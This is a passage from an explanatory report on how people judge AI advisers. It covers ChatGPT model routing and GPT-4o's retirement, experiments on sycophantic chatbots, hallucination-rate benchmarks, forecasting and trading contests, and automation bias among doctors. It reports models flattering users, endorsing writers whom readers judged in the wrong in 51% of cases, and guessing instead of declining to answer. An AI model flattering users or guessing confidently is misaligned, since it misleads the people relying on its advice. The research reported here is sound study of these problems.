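*GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI made GPT-5 the only option without notice and that its router failed straight away. After protests, OpenAI gave paying users their earlier models back. Some people had grown attached to GPT-4o, which had a reputation for people-pleasing, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI (2026) says it brought GPT-4o back because some subscribers wanted more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model, and because they preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. The protests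 are weak evidence that people wanted flattery, because they followed a broken router, the sudden loss of a familiar product and a change of tone, all in the same week.

### How few people had chosen a reasoning model

Three days after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published figures on the use of reasoning models (Dataconomy, *OpenAI now gives all GPT-5 users more reasoning power*, 2025). The share of free users who used one on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share among subscribers to Plus, a paid plan, from 7% to 24%. Willison (2025) remarked that the figures showed "quite how few people used the old model picker" to upgrade from GPT-4o.

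Plus subscribers had paid for access to the reasoning models and could select one from the menu, yet on a typical day 93% of them didn't. If the mix of subscribers stayed the same, at least 17 of every 24 who used reasoning on a day in August would not have done so under the old arrangement. Altman didn't separate people who chose reasoning from those the router sent to it, so some may have selected it out of curiosity about the new model. Leaving reasoning off isn't always a mistake, since many questions are easy and a quick answer is useful. But most people couldn't tell from names like "o3" and "o4-mini" which model to ask about a pension, and many probably never considered the choice.

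Most people used GPT-4o when it was the default. After August 2025, only paying users could select it, and by January 2026 only 0.1% of all users did so on a given day, according to OpenAI. That total includes free users, so the figure understates GPT-4o's popularity among those who could choose it. If one user in twenty paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of paying users. Even so, the great majority of people who could have gone back to the more agreeable model stayed with the default.

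OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, though business customers could keep using it inside their own customised chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. OpenAI says that feedback from the people who had asked for GPT-4o back directly shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that users can now adjust ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm. A fairly small group of subscribers therefore helped to set ChatGPT's default manner for everyone else.

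### Routing since 2025

OpenAI has since removed most of the automatic routing. On 11 December 2025 it stopped switching free users and Go plan subscribers to a reasoning model when a question looked hard, and gave them the quick GPT-5.2 Instant by default. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* attributed the change to cost and said the company was betting people wouldn't notice. Few people could have noticed from the answers alone, because someone who gets a fluent reply from the quick model doesn't see what the reasoning model would have written.

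By March 2026, users who wanted automatic switching had to turn it on in a settings menu. The Decoder's *OpenAI overhauls ChatGPT's model selection* reports that many had found the routing opaque. On 14 September, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* announced the end of automatic switching to reasoning for the Plus and Pro plans as well, though ChatGPT can still switch models for safety reasons.

Users can again choose how much thought goes into an answer. In August, OpenAI gave paying users a slider for this and free users a "Think" button (*Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, 2026). The button is much easier to understand than the old menu of model names, so more people may use it. But they still have to judge how hard their question is before they see an answer, which is difficult for someone who doesn't know the subject. For example, whether two medicines can be taken together can look like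 a simple question even when it isn't.

People who deliberately choose a setting may still not get what they picked. In January 2026 OpenAI shortened the standard thinking time for GPT-5.2 because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. By mistake, it also shortened the "Extended" setting. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* date the error to 10 January and the correction to 4 February, so for 25 days people who had asked for the longest thinking on that menu got less than they had before. The intended change shows that following users' approval can favor speed as well as flattery. Faster answers may be less accurate, and users mostly can't see that, though they can see the speed.

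The free and paid products now run different models. In OpenAI's own test on financial, medical and legal questions, GPT-5.6 Luna, the free model, made factual errors in about 62% fewer of its answers than GPT-5.5 Instant. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the paid model, the reduction was 68%. These figures imply that the free model gave answers with factual errors about 19% more often than the paid one (0.38 divided by 0.32). The paid model was more accurate, but the difference between the two was much smaller than the improvement either made over GPT-5.5 Instant. In October GPT-6 replaced them, again with a Sol version for most paying users and a Luna version for free ones.

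### Flattering advice in personal conflicts

OpenAI's accounts show that users' ratings favoured the flattering version of GPT-4o, but not how the flattery affected people. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments that tested the effects of such flattery on 2,405 participants in the United States.

In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum's readers had decided that the person asking was in the wrong, but participants were not told this. They then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what the person had done. In the third experiment, 800 people each recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. Cheng and colleagues made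 the chatbot sycophantic for some participants and not for others.

The table gives the estimated effect of the sycophantic version compared with the critical one, in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

| What participants rated | First experiment (imagined dispute) | Second experiment (imagined dispute) | Third experiment (own conflict, live chat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
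| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Willingness to return for similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the imagined dispute, and 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one.

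The live chat was closest to real use and had the smallest effects. Its margin of error implies that participants' answers about returning typically varied by about 2 points. If the answers roughly followed a bell curve, then in about 59% of random pairings, the person who had talked to the flattering chatbot would be keener to return than the person who had talked to the critical one. That is a modest effect on one person, but a company with hundreds of millions of users would notice it in its figures.

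Participants often described the flattering models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In the second experiment, flattery had a stronger influence on participants who saw the adviser as more objective. People who want an impartial adviser may therefore choose one that agrees with them and give its agreement extra weight.

A warm tone mattered much less than agreement. In the first experiment, whether replies were friendly and informal or neutral and machine-like made no significant difference to how right people felt, how they rated the response or whether they would return. In the second, participants who were told that a person had written the reply rated it more highly than those who thought an AI system had, but flattery affected both groups about equally. Choosing a cooler-sounding chatbot, or remembering that it is only a machine, therefore probably doesn't protect users much from flattery.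 The results also suggest that developers could offer the warmth that GPT-4o's users missed without the automatic agreement.

The experiments had no neutral condition, because Cheng and colleagues found that people tended to read neutral replies as agreement. The results therefore can't show whether flattery attracted participants or criticism put them off. Each participant encountered only one kind of adviser and said whether they would return, so nobody chose between the two. In the live chat, no outsider judged who was right in the original conflict, and the agreeable chatbot must sometimes have been correct. All the participants were in the United States, and customs about blunt advice differ between countries.

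In a separate test, Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models 2,000 posts from the same Reddit forum, all by writers whom readers had judged to be in the wrong. The models endorsed the writer's behaviour in 51% of cases. The human figure is 0% because the researchers selected only posts with that verdict. The models included GPT-4o and others that developers have since replaced, so the 51% is a better estimate for the models available in 2025 than for current ones.

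### Longer explanations and confidence

People can also trust an answer too much when it doesn't flatter them. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 American participants read a model's answers to academic or trivia questions, with explanations, and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. Most participants lacked the expertise to judge the academic answers themselves, so they had to rely on the explanations.

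In the first experiment, 122 participants read the models' normal explanations and tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. In the second, 179 participants read explanations in three lengths and three levels of expressed certainty. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

The researchers also measured the model's confidence by the probability it gave to its own answer, which chatbot users don't normally see. When they matched the wording of explanations to that probability, opening with doubt if it was low, participants' estimates moved closer to the model's real accuracy. Participants also got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, which matters more to someone deciding which answers to check.

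The models were GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all now old. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, and the models answered only 50% to 63% correctly. People's confidence would be less misplaced with a more accurate model. But the effect of length comes from how people read, so there is little reason to expect it to disappear with newer models.

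OpenAI's May 2026 update reduced overly long and bullet-heavy responses, and its August update made answers shorter and more direct. Length can raise confidence in a single answer but can evidently be tiresome in daily use. The March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant also cut caveats that OpenAI considered unnecessary. This probably makes the answers more pleasant to read, but if some of those caveats marked real doubt, readers lost the kind of information that helped participants in the experiment.

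### Does competition reward flattery?

If people rate flattering advice more highly and say they would come back for more, companies competing for users seem to have a reason to flatter them. Cheng and colleagues draw this conclusion and doubt that market forces alone will solve the problem. *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter in *Science* about their paper, also treats sycophancy as a predictable result of training on users' preferences, but notes that questions of method remain.

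The April 2025 update supports part of this argument, since users' approval pushed the model towards flattery and persuaded OpenAI to release the update. But OpenAI withdrew it within days, after monitoring that included users' feedback, so a company can lose approval when the flattery is obvious enough. Milder flattery, the kind participants called objective, is less likely to provoke complaints.

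Whether flattery attracts more users in the long run depends on how often people connect a bad outcome with the advice. Suppose a frank chatbot and a flattering one share a market. Each month, 5% of the frank chatbot's users move to the flattering one, and 4% move the other way. The shares settle when the two flows are equal, which leaves the flattering chatbot with 56% of users (5 divided by 9). Suppose its flattery also leads 10% of its users into a serious mistake every month. If one in ten of those people blames the chatbot and leaves, its monthly losses rise to 5% and its share falls to 50%. If half of them do, its losses rise to 9% and its share falls to 36%.

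People can connect advice to its results when the results come quickly. In Jaquiery and Yeung's experiments, participants clearly favoured the accurate adviser over the agreeable one only if they had learned the right answers. A programmer whose code fails finds out within minutes. Someone whose chatbot said they owed their sister no apology may never learn that an apology would have ended the quarrel, and may blame the sister for the continuing silence. Competition is therefore more likely to reward flattery in personal advice than in programming.

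Sycophancy in real conversations seems to follow a similar pattern. In 2026 Anthropic ran an automatic classifier on conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. As Willison quotes the results, 9% of the conversations contained sycophantic behaviour, compared with 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Slow or missing feedback could explain the difference, though people may also argue back harder on these subjects.

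Developers can also override users' ratings. After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before releases and would block a launch over a model's behaviour even if user trials went well. GPT-5's lower score suggests that such testing can work. OpenAI also promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, but this is less reassuring because the flattered participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were also more willing to come back.

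The published measurements don't yet help anyone decide whether ChatGPT or Claude is the franker adviser. OpenAI's figure of under 6% comes from prompts it wrote to provoke flattery, while Anthropic's 9% comes from ordinary conversations, where provocation is rarer. Each company also used its own definition and graded its own model.

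## Forecasting contests, error rates and other public track records

Companies' own measurements of their models are hard to compare, but an outsider can score several models on the same questions. AI models have public track records in forecasting, trading and factual knowledge, but most are too short to distinguish models of similar quality.

### How many answers it takes

Suppose one adviser is right 85% of the time and another 80% of the time. A tester asks each of them different questions of the same kind and wants to find out which is better. By the usual statistical standard, the test should report a difference no more than 5% of the time if the two are equally good, and should detect the real gap 80% of the time. The number of scored answers it needs from each adviser is about

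7.85 × (0.85 × 0.15 + 0.80 × 0.20) / 0.05² ≈ 900

The 7.85 comes from the two percentages in the standard, the part in brackets reflects how much the scores vary by chance, and 0.05 is the gap in accuracy. Because the gap is squared, detecting a small difference takes a very large sample.

| Better adviser's accuracy | Weaker adviser's accuracy | Scored answers needed from each |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 70% | 120 |
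| 85% | 75% | 250 |
| 85% | 80% | 900 |
| 85% | 84% | 20,600 |

Comparing two advisers usually takes fewer questions if both answer the same ones, because hard questions then count against both. If both are wrong on the same 10% of questions, fewer than 500 questions are enough to distinguish an adviser with 85% accuracy from one with 80%.

Most people stop comparing advisers far earlier. After 20 answers from each, the worse adviser is ahead 26% of the time and they are tied 15% of the time. Someone who tries two chatbots for an afternoon and keeps the one that did better will quite often keep the worse one, even if they check every answer.

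### What one mistake is worth

A single bad answer often puts people off an adviser. How far it should change their minds depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the weaker adviser's chance of making the mistake divided by the better adviser's chance. If one adviser is right 80% of the time and the other 85%, the ratio is 0.20/0.15, or 1.33. A person who thought they were equally likely to have either adviser should now think there is a 57% chance that they have the weaker one. Five correct answers would bring that chance back to about 50%.

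Second-hand stories are even less informative. A friend who has asked a chatbot 50 questions is almost certain to have seen at least one wrong answer: the probability is 99.97% for the better adviser and 99.999% for the weaker one. Hearing about a mistake therefore barely helps anyone tell which adviser the friend used. Screenshots of a popular chatbot's mistakes have the same problem, because among millions of users somebody will have found one.

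A mistake is much stronger evidence against an adviser if good advisers hardly ever make it. Suppose a good adviser invents a drug dose once in 10,000 answers and a bad one does so once in 100. The likelihood ratio is 100, so someone who thought there was a 10% chance that the adviser was bad should raise that to 92% after one such answer.

### Scoring forecasts

Forecasts ought to be the easiest advice to score, because their outcomes are public, arrive on known dates and can't be looked up in advance. But the percentage of correct forecasts can mislead. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander points out that "85% right" means nothing unless you know how hard the questions were, since anyone can predict that the sun will rise.

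A model's accuracy score depends heavily on which questions it is asked. In *WorldCup Arena* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2026), six models predicted all 104 matches of the 2026 football World Cup before kick-off. They picked the right outcome 86.5% of the time in the round of 32 and 8.3% of the time in the semi-finals. The semi-final figure is one correct pick out of twelve, since each model predicted only two matches.

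Contests account for differences in question difficulty by giving every forecaster the same questions, and they usually score probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose three forecasters predict rain for each of five days, and it rains on four.

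| Forecast for each day | Score on a wet day | Score on the dry day | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.20 |

All three expected rain every day, so a count of correct forecasts would give each of them four out of five. The Brier score favours the one whose confidence matched the weather. It is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they really believe. If the true chance is p and the forecaster says q, the expected score is

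p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first part is luck that no forecaster can avoid, and the second is zero only if q equals p. Scoring by the absolute difference between forecast and outcome would reward exaggeration, because a forecaster who believed the chance was 80% would do best by saying 100%.

### The Metaculus contests of 2026

The forecasting website Metaculus runs a seasonal contest, the Metaculus Cup, open to people and AI systems. In September 2026 AI systems took the top two places, and Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reports that no AI had won before. In the spring contest, humans came first and second, and an AI system from the start-up Preseen came third.

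The Cup has only about 50 questions, so luck has a large effect on who wins. According to Alexander, only two humans and two bots from the spring top ten were in the top ten again partway through the summer. De Neufville (2026), who works with Preseen, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a bot led the summer standings on 20 August with 661 points, followed by two humans with 621 and 588. By the end, at least one other bot had overtaken both humans.

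Metaculus users had put the chance of a bot winning the summer Cup at 15%. That forecast received a poor Brier score of 0.72, while a forecast of 50% would have received 0.25. But events with a 15% chance happen 15% of the time, so one miss is no reason to stop trusting Metaculus forecasts.

FutureEval, another Metaculus series, compares bots with professional forecasters more carefully. Metaculus chooses its team of ten bots by their results on one set of questions, then compares them with the professionals on a different set. This avoids the flaw in Arena's scores for developers who tested many variants, where the same votes were used both to pick the best variant and to score it.

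*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the team of ten professionals beat the team of ten bots in the forecasting contest by an average of 0.26 points per question. On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two teams gave to the actual outcome. A gap of 0.26 points is therefore like the professionals giving that outcome a 70.2% chance and the bots giving it 70%. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points, which is like 70% against 57%.

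A gap of at least 0.26 points would occur by chance about 94% of the time if the teams were equally good. That implies a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so either team could also have a modest real lead. The improvement since 2025 is much too large to be luck, but the change since spring, when the gap was 1.25 points, could easily be luck.

A team of bots can tie with a team of professionals even if no single bot is as good as a professional. Wilson found that four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, and that a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), Alexander says that the winning bots are usually specialised systems from start-ups, and that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind. One specialised system that Alexander tried took five minutes to make a single forecast,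 which cost $8.

### Parity and near-identical forecasts

ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records), gave a similar result in July. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the gap had probably closed. Here too, parity means that the test did not detect a difference between the two.

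Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and forecasters see the current market price before answering. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that 442 of the benchmark's 527 forecasters scored worse than the price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. If all 527 were exactly as good as the market, a test with a 5% false positive rate would still show about 26 of them beating it. Dominus corrected for the number of forecasters tested, but a start-up advertising one of those 26 results might not.

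The World Cup studies suggest that for some questions the choice of model makes little difference. The six models in Wang and colleagues' study predicted the correct match outcome 63.9% of the time on average, while always picking the bookmaker's favourite would have been correct 64.4% of the time. All six models predicted the same outcome in 76% of matches. Claude finished first with 897 points and GLM last with 813. To test how stable this ranking was, Wang and colleagues recalculated the scores for 10,000 random samples of 104 matches from the tournament, allowing repeats within each sample. Claude came first in only 53.6% of the samples.

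A contest with a different format had a different winner. In *AI World Cup 2026*, Shianifar and Faiud (2026) had ten AI assistants forecast the whole tournament before it started. Two versions of GPT-5.5 came first and second. Gemini came third, though it finished fifth out of six in the match-by-match contest. Shianifar and Faiud warn that such a ranking can depend strongly on the scoring design.

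### Alpha Arena

Contests with money at stake are more exciting, but their rankings are less reliable. In October 2025 the research firm Nof1 started Alpha Arena, a 17-day contest in which six models each received $10,000 to trade cryptocurrencies without human help. Jiemian reported in *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses* that the two Chinese models, Qwen and DeepSeek, made money and all four American models lost money. Qwen finished up 22%, and GPT-5 lost roughly 60%.

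The contest's ranking depended on its closing date, so a newspaper covering it on day nine would have recommended a different model than one covering the final result. DeepSeek led after nine days with $22,031, a gain of 120%, according to ForkLog's *DeepSeek Surpasses GPT-5 in Cryptocurrency Trading Competition*. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives DeepSeek's final balance as $10,489, so it lost more than half its money in about a week.

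The contest was a smaller test than its number of trades may suggest. Cryptocurrencies tend to rise and fall together, so each model in effect had one short run through one market. If a skilled trader gained an average of 5% more than an unskilled one over 17 days, that advantage would compound to about an extra 185% over a year. But if each account typically moved by 10% a day, luck would shift each final balance by about 41%, and the skilled trader would finish ahead only 53% of the time. DeepSeek's balance moved by more than 10% a day on average, so luck probably mattered even more in the actual contest.

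The models' country of origin is no better as an explanation. If all six models had been equally good, the two Chinese ones would have taken the top two places by chance one time in 15.

The Alpha Arena trading contest did measure how much risk each model took, which matters to investors. Guo (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, found that four models made the same top pick in 92% of World Cup matches, yet their betting returns ranged from a loss of 18% to a gain of 10%. People who ask a chatbot about their savings therefore need to know how much it would have them stake, as well as what it predicts. But the amount of risk a model takes can change with the next version. In a later six-week trading test, described in HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World*, GPT-5.4 kept its exposure low, and Kimi K2.5, whose developer had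 no model in Alpha Arena, earned the best return.

### Knowing more and guessing more

For questions of fact, a tester can collect thousands of scored answers in a day. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, does this with AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult questions on subjects including health, law and business. The first version had 6,000 questions. The models answer without web search and are told to answer only if they are confident (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). Another model then marks each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted.

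The firm reports accuracy, the share of all questions that a model gets right, and a "hallucination rate", which is

incorrect answers / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

The rate's denominator excludes correct answers, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. Readers can easily mistake it for the share of all the model's answers that are wrong.

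The table uses the 2025 results. The last two columns and the hallucination rate for Claude 4.1 Opus are derived from the published figures. The final column leaves out partly correct answers.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | Correct answers, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% |
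| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | about 49% | 31% | 54% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 42% |

GPT-5 answered more questions correctly than Claude 4.1 Opus but also guessed more, which is possible because answering correctly and declining to answer when unsure are separate abilities. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate of the four models, but it got so few questions right that the answers it did give were wrong about as often as GPT-5's.

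Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second on accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2. A high accuracy ranking doesn't show how often a model guesses instead of declining to answer.

Which kind of model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose one model knows 60% of the answers and answers 60% of the remaining questions wrongly (its hallucination rate), while another knows 40% and has a hallucination rate of 10%. Out of 100 questions, the first gets 60 right and 24 wrong, and the second gets 40 right and 6 wrong. The first is better only if a wrong answer does less than about 1.1 times as much harm as a right answer does good. That may be true for a pub quiz but probably not for questions about drug interactions.

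A reader who looks only at the company's overall ranking, the Intelligence Index, will hardly notice this difference. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index, and avoiding hallucination makes up 5% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). If the second part is 100 minus the hallucination rate, the model that guesses more gains 2 points from its higher accuracy but loses 2.5 from its higher hallucination rate. If the two models did equally well on everything else, they would be only half a point apart.

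Other tests define "hallucination rate" differently. *KGHaluBench* (2026) found that two older models had the same knowledge score, 38.8%, but hallucination rates of 30% and 59%, because one declined to answer far more often. Those rates appear to be shares of all questions. Under Artificial Analysis' formula, they would be about 49% and 96%.

AA-Omniscience also differs from ordinary use. Few people tell a chatbot to withhold uncertain answers, and many products search the web before answering. The rates are better evidence of how readily a model guesses instead of declining to answer than of how often the product misleads its users.

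### What an overall index hides

General benchmarks are most useful if they predict how well a model does the job someone has in mind. An index that averages over subjects can hide differences between them. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch AI's overall index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software. Someone who used the overall index to choose a model for programming would have picked the one with the lower software score. Jackson and colleagues found a similar pattern in factual knowledge, where models from three companies led in the six subject areas.

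An organisation can get a more relevant comparison by running its own test. A law firm or a benefits office, for example, could give several models questions it has already answered and have its experts mark the replies. Most individuals can't do this because they ask for advice on subjects they don't know well enough to mark the answers.

### Why long and relevant records are rare

Companies replace models faster than a record can build up. ARC Prize, which tests new models on puzzles, lists 13 new entries between 7 October and 20 November 2026. GPT-5.1 was the best general model in FutureEval's spring contest, but Metaculus published those results at the start of September, a day before Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) appeared. The spring contest had 297 scored questions, and Metaculus holds about three such contests a year, so a forecaster would need about a year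 to collect 900 scores. An older model's record is some guide to its successor, because the same company built both, but GPT-4o's sudden change in April 2025 shows how poor a guide it can be.

Testers also replace their questions. In September, Artificial Analysis dropped a science test from its index because the best models had nearly mastered it, and announced more private questions to stop developers from tuning their models to the test. It changed the index again in October, and GPT-6 Astra's score went from 61 to 57, so a reader comparing the two scores would have thought the model had got worse. Private questions make cheating harder, but they also stop readers from checking whether the test resembles what they would ask a model.

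Selective reporting makes a record look better than it is. Developers on Arena did this by publishing only their best variant's score, and a company selling medical AI can do it when reporting its own accuracy. Start-up stories have the same weakness. Alexander met a founder whose AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a betting market in seven months. A gambler staking everything on each coin flip would need about 16 wins in a row to match that, which happens about once in 65,000 attempts. Luck alone is an unlikely explanation, particularly as the founder's company, Preseen, also did well in the Cup, where it couldn't hide a bad result. But founders whose bots lost money have less reason to talk about it. A contest that registers its entrants beforehand and publishes every score is therefore better evidence than a collection of such stories.

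The hardest problem is that forecasting contests ask whether something will happen, while people seeking advice usually want to know what will happen if they do one thing rather than another. Alexander lists such conditional forecasts among the open challenges for AI, since nobody yet knows how far the bots' success carries over to them. They are also hard to score. A person who takes a chatbot's advice to leave a job never sees how the next five years would have gone in the old one, so nobody can mark that answer right or wrong. Researchers could run a trial that randomly assigns many similar people to different advisers and compares their outcomes, but forecasting scoreboards don't do this.

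## Doctors given wrong advice by an AI system

Public track records are rarely long enough to show which of two similar AI advisers is better, so an organisation can easily choose the weaker one. This would matter less if expert users caught its mistakes, but in experiments doctors catch some and miss others. Even doctors trained in AI are subject to automation bias, which means following a machine's wrong advice.

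### Errors planted in ChatGPT's advice

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. They could choose to consult GPT-4o's recommendations alongside their usual resources. For a random half of the doctors, the recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Three other doctors, who didn't know which participants had received the errors, scored the answers on the diagnoses considered, the evidence cited and the next steps proposed.

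Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%. The first group's preferred diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases and the second group's in 76.1%.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because they include the three cases where both groups saw the same good advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the overall 14-point gap in diagnoses would mean a gap of about 29 points on the other three cases. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT. The planted errors can't have affected the rest, so the gap on those three cases among doctors who did consult it would be about 41 points.

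Some of that gap may reflect the benefit of good advice rather than harm from flawed advice. The trial can't separate the two because it had no group working without AI. If good advice corrected mistakes that doctors would have made alone, it would widen the gap even if the flawed advice had no effect. The trial also had no untrained doctors, so although it shows that the training didn't fully protect doctors from flawed advice, it can't show whether the training made them more careful.

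### Whether experience protects doctors

An earlier experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), compared radiologists with different amounts of experience. The 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks, with suggestions from a supposed AI system. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* gives the share of mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

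| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

Experience made hardly any difference to the radiologists' accuracy when the AI's suggestion was right. When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the inexperienced ones to rate the image correctly, but they still got more than half of these images wrong. A hospital that watched its staff use the system only on cases the system handled well might therefore conclude that a junior radiologist with AI is as good as a senior one. Each figure comes from a small group, since there were only 27 radiologists in all.

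Doctors in a larger study seem to have been much better protected against wrong AI advice. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 153 primary care doctors to diagnose skin diseases from photographs with an AI system that was right about 79% of the time. Wrong predictions changed the doctors' accuracy by about two percentage points at most. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

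However, these doctors had few right answers that wrong advice could change. They had to name the disease from a photograph alone, and without AI their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is better evidence that expertise helps. The students were more likely than the doctors to be right only on the images that the AI system got right.

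Xu and colleagues also asked 623 people with no medical background to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. The AI system was right on ten of each person's twelve images. Some participants saw only its prediction and confidence, and others also read an explanation written by GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model.

| What participants saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
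|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Prediction with a written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

The explanations helped overall because the system was usually right. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate system, the version with explanations would do more harm than good once its accuracy fell below about 61% (21.1 / (21.1 + 13.4)). Each ten-point increase in the system's accuracy would raise the accuracy of people who read the explanations by about 3.5 points, and of people who saw only the predictions by 2.3 points. Choosing an accurate system therefore matters more when its explanations are persuasive.

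### How much of an adviser's weakness doctors absorb

The trials published in 2026 used newer models, though companies have since replaced most of these too. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 doctors working in dermatology in 21 countries. The doctors each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then could change their answers after seeing those of Meta's Llama 4 Scout, shown with passages from its sources. They never learned which answers were correct. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

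The study's published counts make it possible to work out what happened to all 736 decisions.

| The doctor's answer | The advice was right | The advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first, and kept | 467 | 31 |
| Right at first, then changed to a wrong one | 6 | 17 |
| Wrong at first, then corrected | 110 | 0 |
| Wrong at first, and still wrong at the end | 61 | 44 |
| Total | 644 | 92 |

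When the advice was right, the doctors' accuracy rose by 16 points, from 73% to 90%. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell by 18 points, from 52% to 34%. If they reacted the same way to a less accurate system, their accuracy would fall by about 3.5 points for every ten-point drop in the system's accuracy. With a system that was right 15 points less often, they would lose about five points, while someone who follows 80% of all advice, right or wrong, would lose 12. The doctors would therefore make up for about two-thirds of the difference in accuracy between the two systems.

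Doctors whose first answer was right were more likely to abandon it after wrong advice if they thought a cited passage supported that advice. They kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the passages supported the advice, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and doctors rated the passages after seeing the model's answer, so those it had already convinced may have rated its sources more favorably. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage about the right disease or drug can seem to prove the answer even when it doesn't.

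Serious harm can also be rare. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that, in a lung pathology trial, accuracy fell after AI assistance in only 32 observations (0.6%). The equivalent figure for Chanda and colleagues' doctors is 3.1% (23 of 736). These figures depend on how often the system is wrong as well as on how people react, so a low one doesn't show that the users would catch a worse system's errors.

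### The Oxford trial of public use

Members of the public have a further problem, because the model has only the information they give it. Bean, Mahdi and colleagues at the University of Oxford ran a randomised trial with 1,298 people in Britain. Participants read medical scenarios, identified the condition and decided what to do, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a GP. The ten scenarios ranged from a common cold to a life-threatening brain haemorrhage, according to Reuters (2026). Participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3, Cohere's Command R+ or their usual source, such as a search engine.

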